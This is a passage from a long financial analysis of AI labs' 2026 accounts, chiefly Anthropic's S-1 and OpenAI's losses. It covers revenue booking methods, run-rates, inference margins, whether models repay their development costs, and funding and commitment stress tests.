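The second-quarter revenue is calculated from the loss and the margin. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter leaves out pay in shares, which cost another $2.6 billion. Anthropic's main measure includes such pay, so on that measure OpenAI's loss would be at least $13.5 billion. Some reports dropped the word "adjusted", including *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), which calls the $10.9 billion an operating loss.

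On the adjusted measure, Anthropic made about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, while OpenAI lost $1.09. The two companies count revenue differently, which makes the exact size of the gap harder to determine, but no plausible difference in accounting would close it.

### SpaceX, Google and Meta

SpaceX had revenue of $18.67 billion and a net loss of $4.94 billion in 2025, according to Research & Development World. These totals cover rockets and satellites as well as AI, so they are of little use for estimating what its Grok models cost. Figures for the AI business alone would only partly help, because SpaceX both develops Grok and rents chips to its rivals. Rent from Anthropic alone could make the AI business look healthier even while Grok's development costs rose and its sales stayed flat.

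Alphabet's 2025 annual report divides the company into Google Services, Google Cloud and a group of smaller ventures. It reports the cost of developing general AI models outside all three, with company-wide costs such as legal and finance staff. Meta reports two segments, social apps and virtual reality, and does not report AI models separately in either.

Alphabet and Meta have a reasonable excuse for not reporting their models' finances separately. Google uses the same Gemini model in its search engine and chatbot and sells access to it to cloud customers, and it also uses the chips that train Gemini to choose advertisements. Any figure for the model's cost or income would depend on how Google divided those shared costs. US rules also let a company define its segments according to how its managers review the business. As a result, the public cannot tell whether Gemini or Llama has ever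 covered its costs, even though both companies publish far longer accounts than any independent lab.

### Sales through other companies' clouds

Even the revenue of the two independent labs is not directly comparable. Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps part of what they pay. Anthropic books the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's part as a sales and marketing cost. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirms that the S-1 uses this method, called gross booking. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) explains that OpenAI treats Microsoft as the seller when customers buy its models through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI therefore books only its own cut, about 20 cents of each dollar, which is called net booking. US rules permit both methods, depending on which company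 is the main provider to the customer.

Suppose a customer pays $100 for a lab's model through a cloud company, which keeps $30, and the lab spends $40 on the computing.

| | Gross booking | Net booking |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $70 |
| Cloud company's part | −$30 | — |
| Computing | −$40 | −$40 |
| **Profit** | **$30** | **$30** |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 43% |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | 2.5 | 1.75 |

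Booking revenue gross doesn't change a lab's profit, but it makes the lab look larger and its margin look thinner. It also raises the compute efficiency ratio, which Anthropic presents to investors as a sign of progress.

The figures in the filing put an upper limit on the effect of the accounting method. More than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the three clouds, and their share of it is included in the $3.17 billion that Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026. If all of that had gone to the clouds, net revenue would have been $13.1 billion, 19 per cent below the reported figure, and compute efficiency would have been 1.47 instead of 1.82. The true adjustment must be smaller, since some of the money paid for advertising and sales campaigns. Growth on this scale would look much the same under either method.

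OpenAI's revenue would be higher under gross booking, which counts the full price customers pay Microsoft for OpenAI's models rather than only OpenAI's cut. Microsoft accounted for $303 million of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If all of that was a 20 per cent cut of cloud sales, customers spent about $1.5 billion, and gross booking would have added about 9 per cent to OpenAI's revenue. Where Microsoft runs the models on its own machines and pays for the computing, OpenAI's cut is nearly all profit, so adding the full price to its revenue without adding Microsoft's costs would be misleading.

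### Run-rate and recognised revenue

Recognised revenue is what a company earned in a past period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent period, usually a month, scaled up to a year. Accounting rules do not define it, so each company chooses which month to use and what to include.

Run-rate and recognised revenue can differ greatly in a growing company. Anthropic's run-rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but it had recognised only $4.59 billion that year. The figures are consistent, because revenue in the last quarter was $2.04 billion, or $8.2 billion over a year, and December was presumably the strongest month. The run-rate was far too low as a forecast, since Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the next six months. Sacra estimates that the run-rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October 2026.

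OpenAI's run-rate caused a dispute in October 2026. Landymore reports that the company put it at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The lower figure roughly fits the third-quarter results OpenAI later reported. Revenue was $10 billion that quarter, equivalent to $40 billion a year, and at the quarter's rate of growth the annual pace would have reached about $52 billion in October. A run-rate of $70 billion would have required a sudden jump in revenue or a broader definition.

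A run-rate also holds only if customers keep buying. At Anthropic, 79 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, and contracts for future sales stood at $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than one quarter's revenue. Five customers supplied about a quarter of the nine-month total, though none supplied more than a tenth. Revenue had been more concentrated in 2025, when two customers supplied nearly a quarter. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of nine-month revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms, and enforcing those rules would remove some of these sales.

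### How accurate the leaks were

Much of what the public believed about these companies before mid-2026 came from leaked projections, but audited or filed figures now exist for some of the same periods. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's forecast, which the company had shown investors that summer, and Patience gives Anthropic's forecast for the second quarter of 2026.

| Figure | Leaked projection | Later accounts | Difference |
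|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.5bn | $4.59bn | +2% |
| Anthropic's compute, 2025 | $6.8bn | $7.33bn | +8% |
| Anthropic's total costs, 2025 | $9.7bn | $12.65bn | +30% |
| Anthropic's loss before financing, 2025 | $5.2bn | $8.06bn | +55% |
| Anthropic's revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9bn | $11.56bn | +6% |
| Anthropic's operating profit, second quarter of 2026 | $0.56bn | $0.97bn | +74% |
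| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $13bn | $13.07bn | +1% |
| OpenAI's total costs, 2025 | $22bn | $34bn | +55% |

The leaked revenue figures were all close to the actual figures. The leaked costs for 2025 were much too low for both companies, which made their losses look far smaller than they were. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions, since Anthropic's projected loss of $5.2 billion left out depreciation and perhaps share-based pay. Its operating loss was almost $3 billion larger.

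Anthropic's 2025 compute is the most useful comparison because the leaked projection divided it into $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference. The filing gives only an audited total of $7.33 billion. The extra $0.53 billion could be depreciation, infrastructure that the projection did not count, or more computing than the company had expected to use. Research would be 56 per cent of the total if the extra was all inference, and 63 per cent if it was all research. The leaked split is therefore consistent with the filing, with research as the larger part, but the audited total cannot confirm it.

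A leaked gross margin for 2026, which Patience put at roughly 50 per cent in June, also fits the filing poorly. At that margin, serving customers would have cost about $5.8 billion in the second quarter, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing. Either the margin had already risen well above 50 per cent or the measure includes costs besides computing, such as the share of sales that cloud providers take.

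### What no filing gives

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's accounts show spending on research compute, the figure that matters most for the cost of a frontier model. Anthropic groups costs by what it bought, so its accounts show total spending on compute but not how much of that went to research. OpenAI groups costs by purpose, and its research total includes compute without listing it separately.

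None of the companies reports the cost of a single model either, and accounting rules do not ask them to.

The contracts are equally hard to price. Anthropic discloses minimum totals and SpaceX a monthly fee, but neither gives a price per chip-hour. Anthropic also doesn't say how much more it pays for short-term computing than for long-term computing, so outsiders can't work out how far its costs will fall when the long-term capacity arrives.

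Strauss and O'Reilly also point out that Anthropic doesn't report what it pays each of its three main cloud partners, all of which own part of it, or how much revenue it earns through each. Nor does it report how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use, its token volumes, or its revenue or cost per token. They want the regulator to require these figures, as it already requires oil and gas producers to report, using common definitions, their output, average price and average cost of producing a barrel.

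The comparison with oil is good up to a point. Token volumes would show whether revenue grows because customers use more tokens or pay more for each one, which matters when prices keep falling. But tokens vary much more than barrels. Sacra lists Anthropic's prices per million tokens as $2 for input to Sonnet 5.5, $10 for Sonnet's output and $50 for output from Fable 5.1. If customers began sending longer documents to the cheaper model, average revenue per token would fall sharply even if prices and margins stayed the same. An average would need a breakdown by model and type of token to be very useful, and the labs would object that this would reveal their costs to rivals.

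The contracts themselves may be easier to obtain. US rules require a company to file any contract on which its business substantially depends, and Strauss and O'Reilly found that Anthropic had not filed its agreements to buy computing from the clouds by 3 November. On 29 May, staff at the US securities regulator had asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its computing agreement with Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Even if the contracts are filed, the prices might stay hidden, because the rules let a company black out terms that are not material and that it normally keeps confidential.

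## Whether a model earns back its development cost

A model has paid for itself when the revenue it brings in, minus the cost of serving customers, exceeds what the lab spent developing it. No company publishes either amount for a single model, so outsiders estimate them from company-wide figures. Their conclusions depend heavily on how they calculate gross margin.

### What counts as a cost of serving customers

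Inference is most of the direct cost subtracted from revenue to calculate gross margin, but labs and analysts differ in how they treat free users, payments to partners and customer support. The table applies four definitions of gross margin to OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion. The computing figures come from *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study that Epoch AI published with the newsletter Exponential View. The support figure is for a hypothetical team of 500 people, each earning the average salary and benefits that the study assumes for OpenAI's staff.

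| Direct costs included | Cost, $bn | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users | 4.5 | 66% |
| Inference for all users | 8.8 | 33% |
| Inference for all users, plus Microsoft's share of revenue | 11.4 | 13% |
| The same, plus 500 support staff | 11.6 | 11% |

Free users make the largest difference, because OpenAI spent almost as much answering them as it did answering paying users. A company can reasonably count that spending as marketing, since the free version is its main form of advertising. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI does so. Its reported sales and marketing costs rose from $300 million in all of 2024 to $2 billion in the first half of 2025, which advertising alone would not easily explain.

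OpenAI's leaked accounts fit this reading. They list $5.73 billion for sales and marketing in 2025, and subtracting about $4.3 billion for free users leaves $1.4 billion for ordinary marketing. The $9.1 billion of costs outside marketing and research would cover inference for paying users and Microsoft's share, with $2 billion left for administration. If OpenAI divides its costs this way, its official gross margin for 2025 was about 46 per cent, a figure not shown in the table.

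Microsoft reportedly receives about 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, though neither company has confirmed the rate. Accountants would normally treat such a payment as a direct cost. Sevilla and colleagues leave it out because it divides the profit between two companies and has little to do with what a model costs to run. That is sensible for judging the technology, but the payment still reduces the money OpenAI has to spend. The cost of support staff makes little difference under any definition of profit.

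Sales through other companies' clouds cause a similar problem. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing behind these sales and gives the cloud company a share of the revenue. In the earlier example of a $100 sale, the cloud company kept $30 and the computing cost $40. The lab's gross margin on that sale is 30 per cent if it counts the cloud company's share as a direct cost, and 60 per cent if it records it under marketing, as Anthropic does.

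### Anthropic's 85 per cent

In late October 2026, just after Anthropic's S-1 appeared, Palazzolo reported in The Information's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* that the company had an 85 per cent margin, more than twice the 40 per cent in its leaked projections for 2025. According to *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, 许's summary of SemiAnalysis's 27 October discussion, this figure is the inference gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying only for the computing that answers customers.

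The analysts also gave a "compute margin" of 41 per cent and an incremental gross margin of nearly 90 per cent. The compute margin is presumably the share of revenue left after all computing costs, including research, because Anthropic's filed figures give 45 per cent on that basis for the first half of 2026 and 42 per cent for the third quarter. The incremental margin applies only to additional sales. At 90 per cent, another $100 of sales costs the company $10 to serve. 许 warns against substituting any of these measures for another or for the company's overall profit margin.

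Anthropic's income statement doesn't separate inference costs from research costs, so it isn't enough to confirm the 85 per cent margin, but it does limit what the margin could be. In the first nine months of 2026 the company took in $33.24 billion and spent $18.81 billion on computing.

| Assumed inference gross margin | Inference, $bn | Research and other computing, $bn | Gross profit, $bn | Gross profit minus research computing, $bn |
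|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.6 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| 75% | 8.3 | 10.5 | 24.9 | 14.4 |
| 85% | 5.0 | 13.8 | 28.3 | 14.4 |

A higher inference margin raises the estimated profit on Anthropic's sales and the estimated cost of its research by the same amount, so the last column does not change. A margin of 50 per cent is hard to believe, because it would put research computing well below the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on it in 2025. If research instead kept the 56 to 63 per cent share of computing that the 2025 figures imply, the margin was between 75 and 79 per cent. The 85 per cent figure is therefore plausible but probably near the top of the range.

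This margin doesn't yet deduct the cloud companies' share of revenue. If that share were as large as everything Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of the year, which was 19 per cent of revenue, an 85 per cent margin would drop to about 66 per cent.

Estimates made before the filing were much lower. PitchBook (2026) put the second-quarter gross margin at about 44 per cent, and the projections that Patience describes had it rising from about 50 per cent to 77 per cent only by 2028. PitchBook also calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation needed margins of 40 to 50 per cent and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, and that a margin below 35 per cent would cut the company's fair value by at least 70 per cent. The 85 per cent figure is not directly comparable with that 35 per cent threshold because they are different measures.

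### Dario Amodei's argument

Gross margin excludes development costs, so a high margin doesn't show that a model pays for itself. Amodei has argued since at least mid-2025 that models do pay for themselves. "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year," he said in an interview that The Decoder reported that July.

He gave a fuller version to Stripe co-founder John Collison in August 2025, which Dubach quotes at length in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. In it, a lab trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. It also spends $1 billion in 2024 on a second model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, when the lab spends $10 billion on a third. Each model earns twice its cost, but the company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025.

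Amodei's example of a $100 million model that brings in $200 million of revenue leaves out the cost of inference, as he acknowledged. At OpenAI's 33 per cent gross margin, that revenue would leave $66 million of gross profit, which is less than the model cost to train. Amodei included inference in an example he gave the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. In it, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run and brings in $4 billion, so it earns $2 billion, while the company spends $10 billion on its successor. He called the numbers stylised, and they aren't Anthropic's accounts.

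The argument has three premises. Each model must return more than it cost. Development spending must grow so fast that the next model costs more than the current one earns, which is why the company as a whole makes a loss. And the money must arrive before a rival offers something as good. Dubach thinks the third premise is the weakest, because an openly released model that matched a $10 billion one after six months could end the period of premium prices. He also doubts that customers will always value a tenfold increase in spending enough to double the lab's money.

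### When the company makes money

The argument reduces to two numbers. Suppose a lab spent S on development last year. Each dollar of that returns r dollars of gross profit this year, and this year's development spending is g times last year's. Ignoring other costs:

Cash flow this year = r × S − g × S = S × (r − g)

A model that earns r times its development cost pays for itself if r is greater than 1. If each model costs g times as much as the one before, the company takes in more cash than it spends only if r is greater than g. When r is between 1 and g, every model is profitable but the company spends more cash than it takes in. The table shows a lab that spends $1 billion on its first model and earns back twice the cost of each model (r = 2).

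| Yearly growth in spending | Year 1, $bn | Year 2, $bn | Year 3, $bn | Year 4, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 10 | −1 | −8 | −80 | −800 |
| g = 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g = 1.2 | −1 | +0.80 | +0.96 | +1.15 |

The first row is Amodei's 2025 example on a larger scale. At g = 2, each model's earnings exactly cover the next model's cost, so the lab needs no new money after the first year but can't repay its investors. At g = 1.2, the lab recovers its original $1 billion during the third year.

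Actual growth rates fall between the first two rows. On Josh You's figures, compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. With a return of 2 and fourfold growth, a lab would lose $2 for every dollar it spent on development the year before.

A shorter delay makes the condition easier to meet. If spending grows by a factor of g each year and gross profit arrives T years after the spending, the return has to exceed g^T. With fourfold yearly growth and a six-month delay, spending has only doubled by the time the money comes in, so a return of 2 is enough to break even. A model that sells quickly can thus support faster growth in spending than one that earns the same total slowly.

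Fast growth in development costs also puts most of a lab's money into its newest model. In Amodei's example, the $10 billion model accounts for 90 per cent of the lab's total development spending. If it returned less than 89 cents on the dollar, the loss would wipe out the profits of both earlier models. If costs grew fourfold from one model to the next, the newest would account for about three-quarters of the total. Past models' profits are therefore weak evidence that a lab will earn back its total spending, and the lab starts developing a more expensive model before it knows whether the current one has earned back its cost.

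Amodei sees two ways for the growth to end. Costs may reach a level that no lab can exceed, after which the business becomes very profitable. Or the models may stop improving, and the lab takes a single large loss on the last one. His conclusions about profit and loss both follow from the formula, provided r stays the same when g falls.

Patel challenged that proviso, suggesting that a lab that stopped training would keep its margins for about two months before its customers left for a better model. On his view, the next model is therefore part of the cost of selling the current one. Amodei replied that the scale-up must eventually slow, because computing can't keep tripling every year in an economy that grows far more slowly. After that, labs would spend roughly the same amount on each new model. He expects three or four companies to survive, as in cloud computing, and says that with so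 few firms, competition does not drive margins to zero. Patel pointed out that there were already three leading firms and that none was making a profit.

They also disagreed about why a lab would choose to make a profit if research were so valuable. Amodei argued that research has diminishing returns. Raising its share of a lab's computing from 50 to 70 per cent makes the training budget only 1.4 times as large, and he thinks the extra money would be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

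Slower growth could raise or lower r. Models might stay on sale for longer if their successors were only slightly better, which would raise the return. But rivals would also find it easier to catch up, and prices would fall. Amodei expects models to stay different enough to prevent this. Patel doubts it, because ideas in AI research spread between companies unusually quickly. Neither has much evidence, since no leading lab has yet stopped increasing its spending.

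### A test on GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues published the most detailed public test of Amodei's claim in January 2026 and revised it in March. OpenAI doesn't report results by model, so the test covers everything the company sold from the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. This "GPT-5 bundle" includes ChatGPT subscriptions and older models such as GPT-4o.

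The revenue estimate starts from two public figures for OpenAI, more than $1 billion in July and an annual rate above $20 billion at the end of the year. Steady growth between the two gives an average of about $1.5 billion a month. The inference estimate allocates the year's $8.8 billion of inference costs in proportion to revenue. The staff cost estimate is based on headcount, visa filings and OpenAI's $6 billion of share awards, and assumes that 40 per cent of staff costs went on running the business and the rest on research.

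| GPT-5 bundle, August to December 2025 | $bn |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference and related computing | −4.3 |
| **Gross profit** | **1.8** |
| Staff, excluding research | −1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 |
| Legal, offices and administration | −0.2 |
| **Result before research** | **−0.1** |

The gross margin was about 30 per cent, and the business roughly broke even before research costs. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers repeated the calculation many times with a range of plausible values for each input. The gross margin fell between 25 and 45 per cent in nine out of ten cases, and the margin after other running costs between −30 and +10 per cent. They were least sure about marketing, the division of share awards, and revenue during the period. In the March revision, they raised the estimate for inference and stopped counting free users' computing as marketing.

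Research spending is harder to assign to a single model. One estimate puts OpenAI's research spending in 2025 at about $15 billion: $8.3 billion on computing, $4.6 billion on staff, $1 billion on data, and the rest on networking, offices and administration. It assigns to GPT-5 only the research done between the release of the o3 reasoning model on 16 April and GPT-5's own launch, which it puts at 35 per cent of the year's total, or about $5.3 billion. GPT-5 earned back well under half of that before OpenAI replaced it. Even a gross margin of 45 per cent, the top of the range, would have produced only $2.7 billion, or about half.

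The 35 per cent share looks too high. If research spending grew steadily by a factor of 2.3 over the year, as the study assumes, those 113 days would account for about 29 per cent of it, or $4.3 billion. But the study's total for the year was too low. OpenAI's leaked accounts later put its research and development costs at $19.18 billion, and 29 per cent of that is $5.5 billion. The two errors nearly cancel, so the study's conclusion still holds.

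### Objections to the GPT-5 result

One objection is that some of the research for GPT-5 will help GPT-6, so charging all of it to GPT-5 exaggerates the loss. Sevilla and colleagues agree but note that GPT-5 also benefited from earlier research on o1 and o3 that they did not count. When they extended the series to include GPT-5.2, it had earned about $4 billion in gross profit by early March 2026, against development costs of more than $7 billion. This raised the share recovered from roughly a third to more than half, which partly supports the objection.

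Comparing whole years avoids having to choose a window. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research compute at about $5 billion in 2024, and its gross profit in 2025 was about $4.3 billion after subtracting the cost of serving free users. That gives r = 0.86, excluding researchers' salaries. Leaving out the cost of free users would double the gross profit and raise r to about 1.7, still excluding salaries. On this test, whether OpenAI's models paid for themselves depends mostly on whether serving free users is a cost of the product or an investment in future customers.

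Another objection is that four months is an unusually short life for a model. Sevilla and colleagues attribute it to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months. At the bundle's gross profit of about $440 million a month, GPT-5 would have needed a year to earn back $5.3 billion. But OpenAI kept its customers when GPT-5 was replaced, and its monthly revenue rose from about $1.7 billion in December to $2.1 billion in February. A lab that keeps its customers from one model to the next has longer to recover its costs, but it also has to pay for each new model.

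Margins may also have improved since. At a 75 per cent gross margin, the low end of what Anthropic's 2026 results suggest, the bundle would have earned about $4.6 billion in gross profit over four months, nearly enough to cover GPT-5's development cost. OpenAI's margin was far lower in 2025, partly because it has so many free users. It has since begun to show them advertisements, which Sevilla and colleagues think could add between $2 billion and $15 billion a year.

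Epoch AI discloses that it has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its conclusion in this case was less favourable than what the labs' chief executives had been saying.

### The argument from token prices

Some people argue that the prices of AI models alone prove that the labs are already profitable. In May 2026, independent cloud companies charged about $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens to run DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that anyone may host. These companies had no research to pay for and little reason to sell at a loss, so their prices probably covered their costs. The leading American labs charged $2 to $5 for input and $12 to $25 for output, for somewhat better models. If their costs were similar, most of the difference was profit, and they could keep selling existing models even if investors refused to fund new ones.

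The weak point is the assumption that costs were similar. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 50 billion parameters for each token. The American labs don't publish the size of their models. If one of those models used ten times as many parameters, it would need about ten times the arithmetic, but its output cost customers only three to seven times as much. List prices also leave out subscriptions, whose heavy users may pay far less per token, and people who pay nothing.

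Anthropic's accounts are better evidence of its inference margin than any price comparison. In the second quarter of 2026, all of its computing, including research, cost 48 per cent of revenue. So even if all that computing had gone to serving customers, the inference margin would have been 52 per cent before the cloud companies took their share.

The other difficulty is that a lab can profit from serving a model and still lose money after paying to develop it. A lab with a 50 per cent gross margin can pay for research that uses half its chips. Suppose it expects to need three times as many chips next year, half of them to serve customers, and wants to use as much computing now to develop next year's models as it will use to serve them. Research alone would need one and a half times as many chips as the lab currently has. Investors or a cloud company would have to fund the difference.

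People who make the price argument reply that this is a problem for each lab, not for the industry. If no lab could afford a successor, the current models would remain the best available and keep selling until their profits paid for the next generation, at a slower pace. A lab short of money could also move chips from research to serving customers within months, if there was enough demand. This is a good answer to the claim that AI would disappear if funding ran out, but it is much less reassuring for an individual lab, because Google can pay for new models out of its advertising profits while an independent competitor cuts back.

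### What Anthropic's 2026 quarters add

GPT-5 was one case at one company in late 2025. Anthropic's results allow a similar test with newer and better figures. The table estimates how many times over Anthropic earned back its earlier spending. To keep the estimates conservative, it counts every cost except inference as development, including marketing and administration, and deducts 19 per cent of 2026 revenue as though all sales and marketing costs were payments to cloud partners. For 2025, it puts inference costs at 60 per cent of revenue, in line with the 40 per cent gross margin that Epoch AI took from press reports.

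| Assumed inference gross margin in 2026 | 2025 spending, repaid in January to September 2026 | Spending in the second half of 2025, repaid in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 times | 0.7 times |
| 75% | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |
| 85% | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

At the more likely margins of 75 to 85 per cent, Anthropic more than earned back its spending over either period, and did so in nine months or less. This is the best evidence so far for Amodei's first premise, but it applies only to the company's models as a group, since a few very successful ones could have made up for losses on others.

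The half-year column is probably closer to how the business works. Azhar (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80 per cent of revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so a large part of Anthropic's 2026 revenue depended on development it was still paying for that year. With spending growing fourfold a year, the return over half a year has to reach 2 before the company takes in more cash than it spends. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.5 are below that, which is consistent with the operating loss of $693 million in the first half.

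Older models still earn money, however. If about 80 per cent of third-quarter revenue came from models released since April, as one of SemiAnalysis's analysts reads the filing, the older ones brought in about $3.4 billion. That is as much as the whole company's revenue in the second half of 2025, and only 28 per cent less than the same models brought in during the first quarter. Some customers, especially large companies, are slow to switch, so a model keeps earning for longer than its release dates suggest.

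Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, which the yearly figures don't show. Lorica (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's IPO* that this is after the cost of training new models. For that quarter, at least, revenue from the company's current models covered their own costs and the cost of developing their successors. Amodei had told investors to expect profits from 2028, but he also told Patel that Anthropic could be profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough.

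His explanation was that labs have to order computing a year or more ahead. In his simplified example, a lab buys $100 billion of it and uses half for research. The other half serves customers and, at a gross margin of two-thirds, brings in $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes $50 billion. In general, a lab covers its whole compute bill when its inference gross margin is higher than research's share of its computing. If demand is stronger than expected, the lab moves chips from research to customers and makes more profit, while weak demand leaves it with more computing for research but a loss.

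The second quarter fits this account well. Revenue was 1,368 per cent higher than a year earlier, while spending on computing had risen 300 per cent, according to 许. The profit therefore partly reflected Anthropic having ordered too little computing. In the third quarter it bought more at short notice, and computing rose to 58 per cent of revenue (钛媒体, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, 2026).

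If the inference margin was 85 per cent in both quarters, research and other development took about 69 per cent of Anthropic's computing in the second quarter and 74 per cent in the third. Both shares are below 85 per cent, so revenue covered the compute bill in both quarters, but a smaller share of it was left in the third quarter for salaries and other costs. Two quarters are too few to tell whether the decline came from a temporary shortage or was the start of a trend.

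OpenAI's 2026 figures are much less encouraging. It lost about $1.22 for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter, on sales of roughly $5.7 billion, according to reporting by The Information cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The loss per dollar grew in the second quarter and shrank in the third. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) finds that OpenAI's annual revenue rate tripled from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. But its computing costs have also been growing about threefold, so revenue growth alone has not closed the gap between revenue and costs, though it nearly did at Anthropic.

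Applying the same repayment test to OpenAI requires one more assumption, about its fourth-quarter revenue. If that revenue only matches the third quarter's $10 billion, OpenAI will take in about $32.4 billion in 2026. It would then need a gross margin of 59 per cent, counting the cost of serving free users, to earn back the $19.18 billion it spent on research and development in 2025. Its margin on that basis was 33 per cent in 2025.

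## Whether the largest labs can sustain their spending

A lab's spending can be sustainable in three senses. Its revenue may cover its running costs, including research. Investors and lenders may be willing to keep covering any shortfall. Or the lab may be able to pay its non-cancellable commitments even if customers buy much less than it planned. A lab can do well on one and badly on another. Anthropic's revenue covered little more than a third of its costs in 2025, yet it raised $65 billion in a single round the following May. A profitable lab could also be unable to pay for a contract it had signed for 2029.

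### Covering running costs

Anthropic is close to covering its costs. In the first nine months of 2026 it made an operating loss of about 4 cents per dollar of revenue, and it would have made a small profit without the third-quarter charge for matching donations. Kahn reports that serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, or 15 per cent of revenue, which is consistent with the 85 per cent inference margin SemiAnalysis described. Anthropic's whole computing bill for the half-year was $8.95 billion, so by Kahn's figure nearly three-quarters of it went on research and other uses. (The same article gives $9.7 billion for research computing, which is more than the whole bill and so probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.) Anthropic could therefore make a large profit by cutting research if it could also stop paying for the chips, but its contracts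 mostly commit it to those payments.

OpenAI is far from covering its costs, but its revenue is growing faster. Between the second and third quarters, revenue grew by about 49 per cent and costs, excluding pay in shares, by about 24 per cent. If both rates held, revenue would catch up with costs in about a year, after another $29 billion of losses. That projection uses only two quarters of data, and few companies of OpenAI's size have kept growing by about half each quarter for long.

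SpaceX's accounts don't show whether Grok covers its costs. Google and Meta can pay for their models with advertising profits, so the models don't need to cover their costs. The two companies' shareholders may still object to lower profits, and both companies have looked for outside money to build faster.

### Raising money from outside

Anthropic had little trouble finding buyers for its shares. It had planned to sell 825 million at $70 to $78 but sold 980 million at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The shares closed their first day just over $97, up 17 per cent, while US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The investment bank Needham set a target price of $150 (Dina, 2026, *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite*), which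 would value Anthropic at about $2.7 trillion. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the opening valuation was "too rich for our tastes", partly because he could not judge how large the market will be or how well Anthropic can defend its position.

OpenAI has had to lower the valuation it seeks from investors. In September, investors offered to value the company at $1.2 trillion, while it thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected. Altman had already ruled out a 2026 listing, according to The Information's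 *OpenAI's Next Round*, and the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

Reports differ on how much of the round OpenAI has raised. On 6 November, Deutscher (2026) gave $11 billion in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Six days later, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) repeated a social media post that cited CNBC for a figure of $15 billion, but on 2 December Radar Digital still put the total at about $11 billion. Even the full $20 billion would cover only five and a half months of losses at the third-quarter rate, though OpenAI may also have money left from earlier rounds.

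| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest valuation | $1.5 trillion at the listing price | $1.25 trillion |
| Run-rate revenue, October 2026 | about $80bn (estimate) | about $50bn (company-stated) |
| Valuation divided by run-rate | 19 | 25 |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6bn | $10.9bn, before pay in shares |

Investors in OpenAI are paying more per dollar of revenue for a company with much larger losses. They may expect it to catch up, perhaps by showing advertisements to its free users. But the high price helps explain why the funding round is filling slowly.

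xAI raises money through its parent. SpaceX's $75 billion listing in June was the largest ever until Anthropic's, according to CBS News. Google and Meta can borrow or sell shares on the strength of profits that don't depend on AI, so they should find money even if investors lose interest in the labs.

### A stress test for Anthropic

Anthropic has $451.6 billion of commitments due between October 2026 and the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. If computing takes 58 per cent of revenue, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, the company needs this much revenue a year on average:

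$451.6 billion ÷ 4.25 years ÷ 0.58 = $183 billion

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. It needs about 2.7 times that, or 2.3 times the $80 billion run-rate that Sacra estimated for the end of October.

The payments start below the average, at $70.7 billion for the 12 months from October 2026, according to EconoTimes. The table compares that amount with what Anthropic's revenue would be if it kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, and if growth slowed.

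| Growth per quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Commitments as a share of revenue |
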